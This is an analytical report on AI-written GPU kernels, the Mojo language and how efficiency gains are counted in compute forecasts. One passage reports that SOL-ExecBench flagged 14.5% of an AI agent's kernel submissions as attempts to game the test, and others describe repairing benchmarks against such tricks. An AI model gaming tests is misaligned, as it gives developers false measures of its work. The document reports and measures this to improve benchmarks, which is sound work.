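Zhang's team at Meta repaired the test by also checking each kernel on negative, larger and much smaller inputs, and by changing a PyTorch setting to make the comparison fairer. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit numbers without the tensor cores, so an AI-written kernel could look impressive just by using them. The setting lets PyTorch use them too, in the TF32 format, which can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast. With both repairs, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its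 kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On chains of operations, nearly all of the drop came from the change in PyTorch's setting.

This result is compatible with METR's because Zhang and colleagues included the slow kernels in their average, while METR replaced them with the original code. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 52% of single operations, 65% of chains and 32% of whole networks. The models, tested in May 2026, had only five independent attempts per task and could not measure and revise their code, so the test probably understates what an AI agent can do.

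Other researchers have repaired different weaknesses:

- METR removed 45 tasks, including some with constant answers. For example, the outputs of a softmax always add up to 1, so their average is the same for any input.
- Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the Stanford group behind the test, uses larger inputs. ReLU now takes 7 milliseconds instead of 0.013, so launch overhead no longer hides differences between kernels.
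- *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a check of whether the submitted kernel code actually runs, after which a second AI model looks for known tricks.

Speedups over PyTorch are an unstable measure even when nobody cheats, because they shrink whenever PyTorch improves. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how close a kernel comes to the shortest time the hardware allows. Its 235 problems come from 124 recent AI models and use BF16, FP8 and NVFP4. A score of 0.5 means a kernel matches a reference kernel, and 1 means it reaches the hardware limit. An AI agent that could test and revise its kernels reached a median of 0.73 on the B200, which is the strongest evidence from 2026 that AI can write good kernels for current hardware. The benchmark's checks flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions as attempts to game the test.

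Even a real speedup of one kernel may shorten training only slightly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites and tests code, sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster.

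The time saved for engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Every new generation of chips needs new kernels, so faster development would let developers use more of a chip's speed soon after its release, even if the kernels were no better than those an expert would eventually write.

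## The Mojo language

Researchers write AI models in Python, but specialists write most fast kernels in C++, with CUDA for Nvidia chips or HIP, AMD's equivalent, for AMD chips. A company that wants to use both usually has to write and tune its most important kernels twice, and often again when a new generation of chips comes out.

Modular ran into this problem while building MAX, its software for running AI models on different makers' chips. Each operation needs a kernel for each number format and each kind of chip, so 50 operations, 5 formats and 6 kinds of chip would require 1,500 kernels. According to Modular's *Mojo vision*, the company considered extending an existing language, such as C++ or Rust, but found that none supported the special features of AI chips. It also considered a small language embedded in Python, which is how Triton works, but Python's grammar would have limited such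 a language. Modular instead built a new language for ordinary processors, GPUs and other AI chips, and released the first version of Mojo in 2023.

### How Mojo works

This Mojo function multiplies two short lists of numbers entry by entry and adds a third list, much as a matrix multiplication does many times over:

```
def multiply_add[n: Int](
    a: SIMD[DType.float32, n],
    b: SIMD[DType.float32, n],
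    c: SIMD[DType.float32, n],
) -> SIMD[DType.float32, n]:
    return a * b + c
```

Each input has a declared type, in this case a list of n 32-bit floating-point numbers. Python has to check the types of a, b and c every time it runs such a line. Mojo's compiler determines them before the program runs, so the compiled program does only the arithmetic.

The n in square brackets is a compile-time parameter. The compiler makes a separate version of the function for each value of n the program uses. A processor with 512-bit registers can hold 16 of these numbers at once, so n = 16 suits it, while n = 4 suits one with 128-bit registers. The number format can be a parameter too. A programmer can therefore write one kernel and have the compiler produce versions for many formats and chips, instead of writing all 1,500 by hand.

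Mojo also requires each value in the program's general memory to have exactly one owner, and its compiler works out in advance when to free that memory. Python keeps track of unused memory while the program runs, which takes time.

The compiler uses MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation), an open-source toolkit for building compilers. MLIR can represent a program at several levels of detail, from whole matrix operations down to single instructions, and a compiler can optimize the program at each level. Modular's compiler stores a kernel with its parameters unset, then fills them in for a particular chip. MAX can also read this stored form and fuse the kernel with adjacent ones.

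Mojo programs can import Python libraries, but they still run in the ordinary Python interpreter at their usual speed. Calling an existing PyTorch script from Mojo therefore doesn't make it faster. To speed it up, someone has to rewrite the slow parts.

### The 35,000-fold speedup

When Modular announced Mojo in 2023, it said the language could be 35,000 times as fast as Python. The test was to draw the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. For each pixel, the program repeatedly squares a complex number and adds a constant, until the result exceeds a limit or 1,000 rounds are done.

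Modular's *How Mojo🔥 gets a 35,000x speedup over Python* (2023) began a series of three posts that rebuilt the result step by step on an 88-core processor. The final speedup was higher, at 68,847x. The speedups from each step multiply, so the last column of the table shows each step's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Step | Total speedup over Python | Gain from this step | Share of the total |
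|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the code with declared types | 46 | 46 | 34% |
| Simplifying the formula | 89 | 1.9 | 6% |
| Using vector instructions | 875 | 9.8 | 21% |
| Using all 88 cores | 68,847 | 79 | 39% |

Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. Each of this processor's vector registers holds eight 64-bit numbers, but the first vector version was only 5.9 times as fast as the one before, partly because neighbouring pixels need different numbers of rounds. Modular gained another factor of 1.7 by processing four registers' worth of pixels together. Uneven work also limited the gain from using multiple cores. Giving each core an equal block of rows made the program only 30 times as fast, since some rows need about a thousand times as many rounds as others. Dividing the work into smaller pieces, so that no core sat idle for long, gave another factor of 2.6.

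The original figure of 35,000 came from a machine with 32 cores (Dakkak, 2023, *Mojo🔥*). The speedup roughly doubled on a larger machine because the Python program still used only one core. Only the first factor, 46, comes from moving the same algorithm out of Python, and other compiled languages, such as C++, would bring the same kind of gain.

Python programmers normally speed up arithmetic with libraries such as NumPy, whose operations run in compiled C. Modular chose the Mandelbrot set partly because this approach works badly on it. NumPy was only 5 times as fast as plain Python, since it kept computing pixels that had already finished. jmkopper (2023), in *Benchmarking Mojo, Julia, and Python + NumPy*, objected that Modular had compared fully optimized Mojo with plain Python, even though most real computation in Python runs in C or C++ packages.

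The objection applies even more strongly to AI training, where PyTorch's compiled kernels already spread the work over the whole chip, so the gains in the table are not available a second time. If Python overhead takes 3% of a training step, removing it completely makes the step

1/(1 − 0.03) = 1.03

times as fast. Making that part 35,000 times faster gives the same answer to two decimal places. Except in small models, where overhead is larger, Mojo could therefore speed up training noticeably only if it led to better kernels.

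### Tests at Oak Ridge

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wrote four scientific programs in Mojo and ran the same code on an Nvidia H100 and an AMD MI300A (Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2025, *Mojo*). They compared its speed with that of the chip makers' own tools, CUDA on the Nvidia chip and HIP on the AMD chip. In the table, 1 means equal speed and higher numbers mean that Mojo was faster.

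| Task | Main limit | H100, relative to CUDA | MI300A, relative to HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating each point of a 3D grid from its neighbours | Memory | 0.82–0.87 | 1.00 |
| Copying, scaling and adding long arrays | Memory | 1.01–1.02 | 1.00 |
| Dot product of two long arrays | Memory | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Simulating how a drug binds to a protein | Arithmetic | 0.59–0.82 | 0.38 |
| Quantum chemistry, 64–256 atoms | Arithmetic, shared updates | 2.33–2.52 | 0.007–0.008 |
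| Quantum chemistry, 1,024 atoms | Arithmetic, shared updates | 0.02 | – |

Mojo did well on tasks limited by memory. On the H100, it was slower than CUDA in the grid task because its compiler used 24 registers per thread, compared with CUDA's 21. It was also slower in the dot product because the CUDA version used settings chosen specifically for Nvidia chips, while the Mojo version had to stay portable.

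The drug simulation was slower partly because Mojo lacked "fast math", a compiler option that trades a little accuracy for speed. On the H100, Mojo was faster than CUDA without fast math but slower than CUDA with it. On the AMD chip, Mojo was slower than HIP even when HIP ran without the option.

The quantum chemistry results are the most extreme. This program makes heavy use of atomic operations, in which many threads update the same place in memory one at a time. With 256 atoms, Mojo took 25 seconds on the AMD chip and HIP took 0.18. On the H100, Mojo was 2.5 times as fast as CUDA at that size, but with 1,024 atoms it took 147 seconds and CUDA took 2.7. Godoy and colleagues could not explain the H100 results and suspected an unusual weakness in Mojo on the AMD chip. They warn that their overall score for this task, 0.92, is misleading because it is close to a tie only because very good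 results cancel out very bad ones.

These tests are only indirect evidence about AI. Most of the computation in training uses tensor cores and low-precision number formats, and none of the tasks relies on either. The memory-limited results are more relevant, since memory also limits training steps such as normalization. The tests date from 2025, a few months after Mojo gained support for AMD's MI300 chips and a year before version 1.0, so some of the weaknesses may be gone.

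Godoy and colleagues also found that writing Mojo for GPUs was still fairly low-level work. Programmers have to manage threads and memory much as they do in CUDA, and must fix array sizes and layouts before the program runs. The benefit in these tests was having one version of the code for both chips.

### Modular's own kernels

Modular has published better results for matrix multiplication, the operation that matters most in AI. *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell* (Taha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of kernels that the company's engineers wrote in Mojo for Nvidia's B200. The results are the company's own and are for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

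| Version | Trillion FLOP/s | Share of cuBLAS speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest kernel, no tensor cores | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| With tensor cores | 155 | 8.8% |
| With better data layout and cooperation between multiprocessors | 360 | 20.4% |
| Loading the next data during the multiplication | 1,430 | 81.1% |
| Overlapping the writing of results and the scheduling of tiles | 1,773 | 100.6% |

The last version is more than 300 times as fast as the first, although both are in Mojo. Nearly all of that speedup comes from knowing how the chip works, and Mojo only lets programmers use that knowledge. The final kernel was slightly faster than cuBLAS, but with 8,192 × 8,192 matrices it reached only 90% of cuBLAS's speed before further tuning.

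Programmers can match cuBLAS without Mojo. In *tcgen05 for dummies*, gau-nernst reached 98% of cuBLAS's speed on matrices of the same size with plain CUDA C++. *Outperforming cuBLAS on NVFP4*, by cudaforfun, lists other programmers who came close to cuBLAS or beat it on Blackwell. Modular's result is therefore weak evidence that Mojo can produce faster kernels than CUDA.

Compile-time parameters help when one kernel has to handle many matrix shapes. One multiplication in Google's Gemma 3 27B model produces a 512 × 8,192 matrix. With the tile size that worked best on square matrices, the kernel divides this into 128 blocks, which leaves 20 of the B200's 148 multiprocessors idle. A slightly narrower tile gives exactly 148 blocks, each with an eighth less work. Modular's tools try such settings automatically, and Taha and colleagues report that MAX matched the best alternative or beat it by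 up to 6% when running this model. If matrix multiplication takes 70% of the time, making it 6% faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.04, slightly more than the gain from removing all the Python overhead in the earlier example.

### Releases and ownership

For its first three years, Mojo changed so often that outside programmers had trouble maintaining long-term projects. Modular (2026) released version 1.0 on 11 August to end this. Later 1.x versions should mostly add features without breaking existing programs. The standard library is less settled, and Modular's *Mojo FAQ* describes every function in it as unstable unless the function's documentation says otherwise. Modular's *The path to Mojo 1.0* (2025) also describes a planned version 2.0 that will break some existing code, with a gradual transition.

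Modular published the compiler under the Apache 2.0 licence on 18 August, a week after version 1.0, according to its announcement, *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* (2026). Anyone can now modify the language and adapt it to new chips. Modular did not accept outside changes to the compiler until version 1.1 in September, according to Linuxiac's *Mojo 1.1 Programming Language Opens Its Compiler to External Contributions* (2026).

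Modular originally planned to make Mojo a superset of Python, so that any Python program would also be a valid Mojo program, but it has given up that aim. Willison (2026), in *Mojo🔥 is now open source*, dates the change to around August 2025. Modular's *Mojo roadmap* now says that Mojo "may or may not" become a full superset, and suggests that AI coding tools can help people convert their programs. The change makes adoption harder, because AI developers have large amounts of Python code that they would have to translate or leave as it is.

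Qualcomm (2026), best known for phone chips, announced in June 2026 that it would buy Modular, and completed the purchase on 29 July. NAND Research's *Qualcomm Acquires Modular for its Hardware-Agnostic AI Software Layer* gives the price as about $3.9 billion in stock. Chris Lattner, Modular's co-founder and the creator of the Swift language, became an executive vice president at Qualcomm. Qualcomm says it will keep Mojo and MAX as products.

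### Use in large-scale training

There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a large AI model with Mojo. Leading developers disclose little about their software, so some may have tried it privately, but Mojo still lacks much of what such training needs. Large models are trained on thousands of chips in many machines, and when Modular released version 1.2 in October 2026, it had not yet started work on Mojo's support for programs that run across several machines. A developer would have to use other software for this.

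Training also needs a backward pass. PyTorch computes a model's gradients automatically, whereas MAX has focused on running finished models. In *Getting started with deep learning*, a thread on Modular's forum, a user quoted older documentation saying that MAX's interface for building models did not support training. In 2026, another user was still asking whether Modular planned to add training support or leave it to volunteers, in *First-class autodiff/training in MAX*. That user also recalled that Modular's team had hoped in 2023 to generate backward kernels automatically from forward ones.

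The known commercial use of Modular's software is running models for customers. Modular's *ModCon 2026* (2026) reports that its platform processes billions of tokens per minute and names the Chinese developer MiniMax as a customer. Reinforcement learning can spend most of its time generating answers, so MAX could help with that part of training before Mojo fully supports training, though there is no public example of this.

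### The case for an effect on AI progress

Mojo's greatest potential effect is on the choice of chips. On paper, AMD's MI455X is slightly faster than Nvidia's Rubin in 8-bit arithmetic, but a developer whose kernels are in CUDA can't simply switch to it. NAND Research calls this dependence on CUDA Nvidia's most durable advantage. If developers could run the same code on either chip, Nvidia would face more pressure on prices, and new chip makers could enter the market without first persuading programmers to learn their tools. By August 2026, Modular had extended its platform to Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Qualcomm's chips.

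If this competition cut the cost of computing by 20%, the same budget would buy 1.25 times as much computing, equal to about seven weeks of growth in frontier training compute at the current rate. That gain would be larger than most of the FP8 speedups measured since 2025, but it would happen only once unless prices kept falling faster than before.

Mojo could also help developers make good use of new chips sooner. Modular wants the work of supporting a new chip to depend on how much the chip differs from earlier ones. Suppose new kernels make a chip 1.3 times as fast, and a more portable language makes them available six months earlier in the chip's four-year working life. The chip would then do about 3% more work over its life. The benefit to frontier developers could be somewhat larger, since they tend to use chips most heavily for training while the chips are new.

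However, developers already have other ways to get these benefits. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes Triton as widely adopted and competitive with CUDA in speed, although Yadav and colleagues found it well behind cuBLAS on the B200. Triton also runs on AMD's chips and fits into PyTorch, so developers can use it without replacing the rest of their software. Google has trained large models on its own TPUs for years without Mojo. The companies that use the most compute have the resources to write separate kernels for each chip, so a portable language probably helps smaller companies more.

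CUDA's position also depends on the libraries and tools that Nvidia and others have built around it. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote kernels in CUDA, including one for DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts layers. That kernel combined new code with two Nvidia libraries, and used cuBLAS for the largest inputs. A Mojo programmer would have to find or write equally fast replacements for these libraries.

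AI agents could weaken CUDA's dominance or strengthen it. They make it easier to translate CUDA kernels into Mojo, but also into each chip maker's own language, which would reduce the need for a portable language like Mojo. For now, agents have more experience with CUDA and Triton, the languages on which most research into AI-written kernels has concentrated, according to *TritonRL* (2025). Godoy and colleagues note that language models had little Mojo code to learn from in 2025. Modular has since published its compiler and instructions for AI coding assistants, so Mojo's disadvantage may shrink.

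Qualcomm's ownership gives Mojo a wealthy backer, but rival chip makers may not want to depend on a competitor's software. The open licence partly protects them, since they could continue developing Mojo without Qualcomm. MAX has a separate licence that allows free commercial use, according to Modular's *MAX is now source available and open to everyone*. Modular also plans an alliance with other hardware makers. Mojo's effect on chip prices will depend heavily on whether Qualcomm's larger rivals join the alliance, because a language that runs well only on smaller makers' chips would put little pressure on Nvidia to lower its prices.

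## How efficiency gains are measured and counted

Analysts usually track the inputs to AI with three measures: physical compute, algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance (the number of operations per second that a dollar's worth of chips can do). Forecasters estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying growth rates from different measures, so they count a gain twice if it appears in two of them and miss it if it appears in none.

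### Where FP8 and a faster kernel show up

Suppose one company makes a training run 1.3 times as fast by using FP8, and another gets the same speedup from a better kernel. Neither change alters the model or the data, so both runs still take 6ND FLOP.

| Ledger | Usual unit | 1.3-fold speedup from FP8 | 1.3-fold speedup from a kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | FLOP per training run | No change, or 1.3 times if the developer uses the saved time for a larger run | The same |
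| Hardware price-performance | Peak operations per second per dollar | No change, or 2 times if the analyst switches from 16-bit to 8-bit speeds | No change |
| Algorithmic efficiency | FLOP needed for a given result | Slightly worse, because of rounding | No change |

In practice, developers use the saved time for more training. If a company keeps its chips busy for 100 days either way, the faster run processes 1.3 times as many tokens, and its FLOP count rises by the same factor. The fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute on Epoch AI's dashboard therefore already includes any contribution from formats and kernels, so multiplying it by a separate factor for FP8 would count FP8 twice.

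The same dashboard gives a rough idea of how large the contribution has been. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, so the FLOP a developer gets per dollar have grown 1.43-fold a year. Epoch AI has estimated the yearly improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness at 30% and, more recently, at 49%. The lower estimate leaves about 10% a year for better utilization and for format gains that the hardware figure misses, while the higher one leaves nothing. These rates cover different periods, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the published utilization figures, which have not risen since 2022.

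### One chip, several speeds

The size of the hardware gain depends heavily on the number format. The table compares Nvidia's B300 with the H100 in trillions of operations per second without sparsity, except in the last row, which uses trillions of operations per second times bits.

| Measure | H100 | B300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, no tensor cores | 67 | 80 | 1.2 |
| 16-bit floating point | 990 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
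| 8-bit floating point | 1,980 | 4,500 | 2.3 |
| 8-bit integers | 1,980 | 160 | 0.08 |
| Fastest format on each chip | 1,980 | 13,500 | 6.8 |
| Operations × bits, best format | 15,840 | 54,000 | 3.4 |

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds, so it leaves out gains from shorter formats. A long series based on 8-bit integer speeds would also be misleading, because Nvidia removed most of the hardware for that format from the B300, and the newer chip would look twelve times slower than the old one.

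Epoch AI counts large stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, it divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations, either floating-point or integer, by that of an H100. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes major developers now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and running models. The count is based on specification sheets, so it doesn't change when a company switches from BF16 to FP8.

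Epoch AI says the choice of format rarely matters when counting H100-equivalents, because a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. This holds for the H100 and the B200, but Nvidia's Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. One Rubin therefore counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents based on 8-bit peak speed, but gives a developer who trains in BF16 only 4.0 times the peak speed of an H100. As Rubin chips spread, the global count of H100-equivalents will grow faster than the capacity available to developers who stay with 16 bits.

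US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840 in both BF16 (990 × 16) and FP8 (1,980 × 8), so halving the bit length raises the TPP only if the speed more than doubles. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider case by case whether to license exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these limits as roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X performs 2,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,800, just under the limit.

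TPP treats formats neutrally only if halving the bit length exactly doubles the speed. The B300 scores 36,000 in 8 or 16 bits but 54,000 in 4 bits, because Nvidia gave it extra 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin scores 64,000 in 16 bits and 140,000 in 8. The rule therefore rates such chips by what they can do in short formats, even if the buyer plans to use long ones. That seems reasonable for a security rule, since a buyer can change formats later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), reports that since 19 November the controls have also covered data centres that use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

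### The 49% a year

Epoch AI's current estimate of price-performance also multiplies operations by bits. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides it by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose from 0.56 trillion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over the market.

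In principle this method removes the effect of shorter formats, but some of it still seems to be included. By the end of 2025 more than half of all spending went to the GB300, which Epoch AI rates at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 1.76 for the GB200. The GB300 and GB200 are equally fast in 16 bits, so the difference probably comes from the GB300's extra 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI also puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a chip from 2016, and only the 4-bit speed gives a ratio near that. Rating the GB300 by its 16-bit speed and refitting the trend to the published quarterly figures lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year, which is the rate that developers who do not use 4-bit arithmetic have had so far.

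Performance per dollar also depends on how chips are priced. Epoch AI uses market prices for Nvidia's chips but manufacturing costs plus suppliers' margins for Google's and Amazon's, since those companies mostly use their chips themselves or rent them out. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e comes out at 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar.

Over a longer period the formats had a much larger effect. Raw speed in a fixed format grew about 20% a year. Epoch AI credits tensor cores and shorter formats with additional average gains of 6- to 13-fold over ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, including 11-fold for 16-bit floating point. At 20% a year, raw speed would take 13 years to grow 11-fold. A price-performance trend that starts with 32-bit chips and ends with 16-bit ones therefore includes a large gain that later chips cannot repeat.

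### Is progress fourfold a year?

The best-known dispute about how to count these gains began with an estimate from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he measures compute multipliers in dollars instead of FLOP. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, many of about 1.2, some of about 2 and a very few of about 10. In 2020 his team estimated that algorithmic progress alone was worth a factor of 1.68 a year. He guessed that the figure in 2025 was about 4.

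Measuring in dollars captures the gains from kernels and number formats that a count of FLOP misses. A company that wants to know how good a model it can afford next year needs the total gain from all sources. Amodei also has some evidence for his fourfold yearly rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. A fourfold yearly gain would have cut the cost only 5.7-fold over those 15 months. He argues that DeepSeek-V3, which many people took for a breakthrough in cheap training, was at best on the same trend. But prices include profit margins, and Amodei doesn't break down the fourfold figure.

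In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that so much progress can have taken place. He thinks three popular estimates describe different things, though they seem to confirm one another: Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute needed halves every eight months, Amodei's estimate of a fourfold gain, and the threefold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found in the cost of running models.

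Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself with well-chosen settings, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He reads Amodei as claiming a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years. Better data could explain part of the difference, but he suspects that much of it comes from optimizations for particular hardware, such as kernels and shorter number formats. These might make a hasty first version 20 times as fast, and a version that engineers have worked on for months perhaps 3 times as fast. These gains cannot keep compounding every year, because hardware utilization cannot exceed 100% and a number needs at least one bit.

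He therefore suspects double counting. In one of his examples, a company has 60% utilization and buys more chips. The larger cluster causes new delays, and utilization drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company doubled its chips, it now gets twice as much computing as before, but someone who counts both a doubling of compute and a 1.5-fold gain from the engineers' work would record a threefold gain. Attention kernels fit this pattern. FlashAttention-4 was a major redesign, yet it reached about the same share of the B200's peak as its predecessor had on the H100.

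Byrnes stresses that he has never trained a language model and wrote the post quickly, and his reading of Amodei is questionable on two points. First, Amodei says the rate is fourfold a year "today" and has probably risen a lot since 2020. If it rose smoothly from 1.68 to 4 over those five years, the total gain would be about 120-fold, compared with 1,000-fold at a constant 4. Byrnes considers this reading too generous. Second, Amodei writes that new hardware shifts the cost curve in the same way, and that the 1.68 left out "efficiency and hardware", so the 4 may include both. Dividing out a 49% yearly gain from hardware would leave 2.7-fold a year. On that reading, Amodei has not counted anything twice, but readers count hardware twice if they treat the 4 as algorithmic progress alone and multiply it by the growth in hardware.

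### A chip upgrade that brings a shorter format

Byrnes's other example is a new chip that supports a shorter number format. Engineers make the format work, costs fall 1.3-fold, and the company attributes the saving to its algorithms. Byrnes would count this gain as hardware progress. Whether he is right depends on how the analyst measures hardware.

Suppose a developer training in BF16 moves from H100s to GB200s, which offer 1.76 times the peak BF16 performance per dollar, and utilization stays the same. The developer then switches to NVFP4, which makes training 1.5 times as fast, but rounding makes the model need 10% more FLOP to reach the same loss. The switch in format therefore multiplies training efficiency by 1.5/1.1, or 1.36. Together, the new hardware and format provide 1.76 × 1.36, or 2.4, times as much effective training per dollar.

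| How the analyst measures hardware | Hardware gain per dollar | Left for format and software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, or operations × bits | 1.76 | 1.36 | 2.4 |
| Operations in the format the developer uses | 7.0 | 0.34 | 2.4 |

The second row starts from the chip's 4-bit peak, four times its 16-bit peak. Training became only 1.5 times as fast, so utilization fell sharply and the software factor is below 1. The mistake Byrnes has in mind is multiplying 7.0 by the engineers' 1.36, which would give 9.6, four times the correct figure. A company could also record the whole 2.4 as a compute multiplier, and a forecaster who then multiplied it by 1.76 for better chips would get 4.2.

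With the measure in the first row, however, the 1.36 is not counted as a hardware gain, so excluding it from the software gains would omit it entirely. Epoch AI's price-performance series is close to this case for the GB200. Byrnes's rule therefore suits trends in plain operations per second but would undercount gains when combined with a trend in bit-operations.

The engineers' contribution is real, as Amodei's accounting implies, because without it the developer would have gained only a factor of 1.76. But the same recipe would not speed up the arithmetic on an H100, which has no 4-bit units, and the engineers can move from 16 to 4 bits only once. These limits favour Byrnes on whether such gains can sustain a fourfold yearly rate.

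### Studies that count FLOP

Most research on algorithmic progress avoids the problem by counting FLOP instead of dollars. This excludes hardware gains from the estimate, but it also excludes gains from systems work.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigated which inventions account for the measured gains. The study replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate effects predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main design for language models before the Transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9. Algorithmic gains can therefore overlap with each other, and a company that multiplies the gains from many separate tests will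 probably overstate its progress.

They then trained both designs at sizes up to 29 million parameters and found that the Transformer's lead grew with compute. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
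| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain per year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period from published results, and better data may explain part of the gap. The factor of 352 is the least well supported number in the table, because it comes from extrapolating a trend in tiny models across several orders of magnitude.

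FlashAttention contributes nothing to these figures, as the researchers acknowledge, because it saves time without saving FLOP. The figures also leave out a large practical advantage of the Transformer. An LSTM has to process a text one token at a time, while a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps a GPU much busier.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from capabilities instead of loss. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. They then related it to training compute:

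capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of everything else, including algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

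That figure is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. It looks similar to Amodei's 4 but doesn't confirm it, because Ho's team left hardware out. A sixfold gain combined with a 49% improvement in chips would cut costs about ninefold a year. A faster kernel changes neither side of the formula. FP8 can only make b look worse, because the formula includes any harm from rounding but not the speedup.

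The newest of these studies, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), separates the effect of models from that of data. It uses one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of recipe and text and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than their losses, because loss on one kind of text would favour models trained on similar text.

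At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, a gain of 1.9-fold a year. An H100 delivering 400 trillion FLOP/s could do a run of this size in seven hours. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. They did not test synthetic data.

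They also caution against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main benefit was making larger amounts of compute usable at all, citing FlashAttention and other kernel work as examples. Their experiment could not measure that benefit, because every model in a comparison received the same number of FLOP, regardless of how long those FLOP took to run.

### Why GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

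A comparison in dollars does include systems work. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3s for 168 hours. At $8 an hour each, that cost about $43,000. Seven years later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project, reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight H100s, for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes suggests how the gain might break down:

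600 = 6 (hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (data)

Only the total and the first factor rest on data. The first factor, 6, comes from Epoch AI's older trend of 30% a year, which compounds to 6.3 over seven years. Byrnes guessed the other three to show that his account could produce the right total, and 4 × 5 × 5 would have shown this equally well.

The chips' specifications support the figure of 6. Google priced the TPU v3 by the board of four chips, so the 32 units were probably boards. At full speed, they would have done 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP in 168 hours, and nanochat's H100s would have done 8.6 × 10^19 in three hours. Peak FLOP per dollar therefore rose 5.4-fold, and the peak FLOP required for training fell about 110-fold, so the product of the three guesses, 100, is about right.

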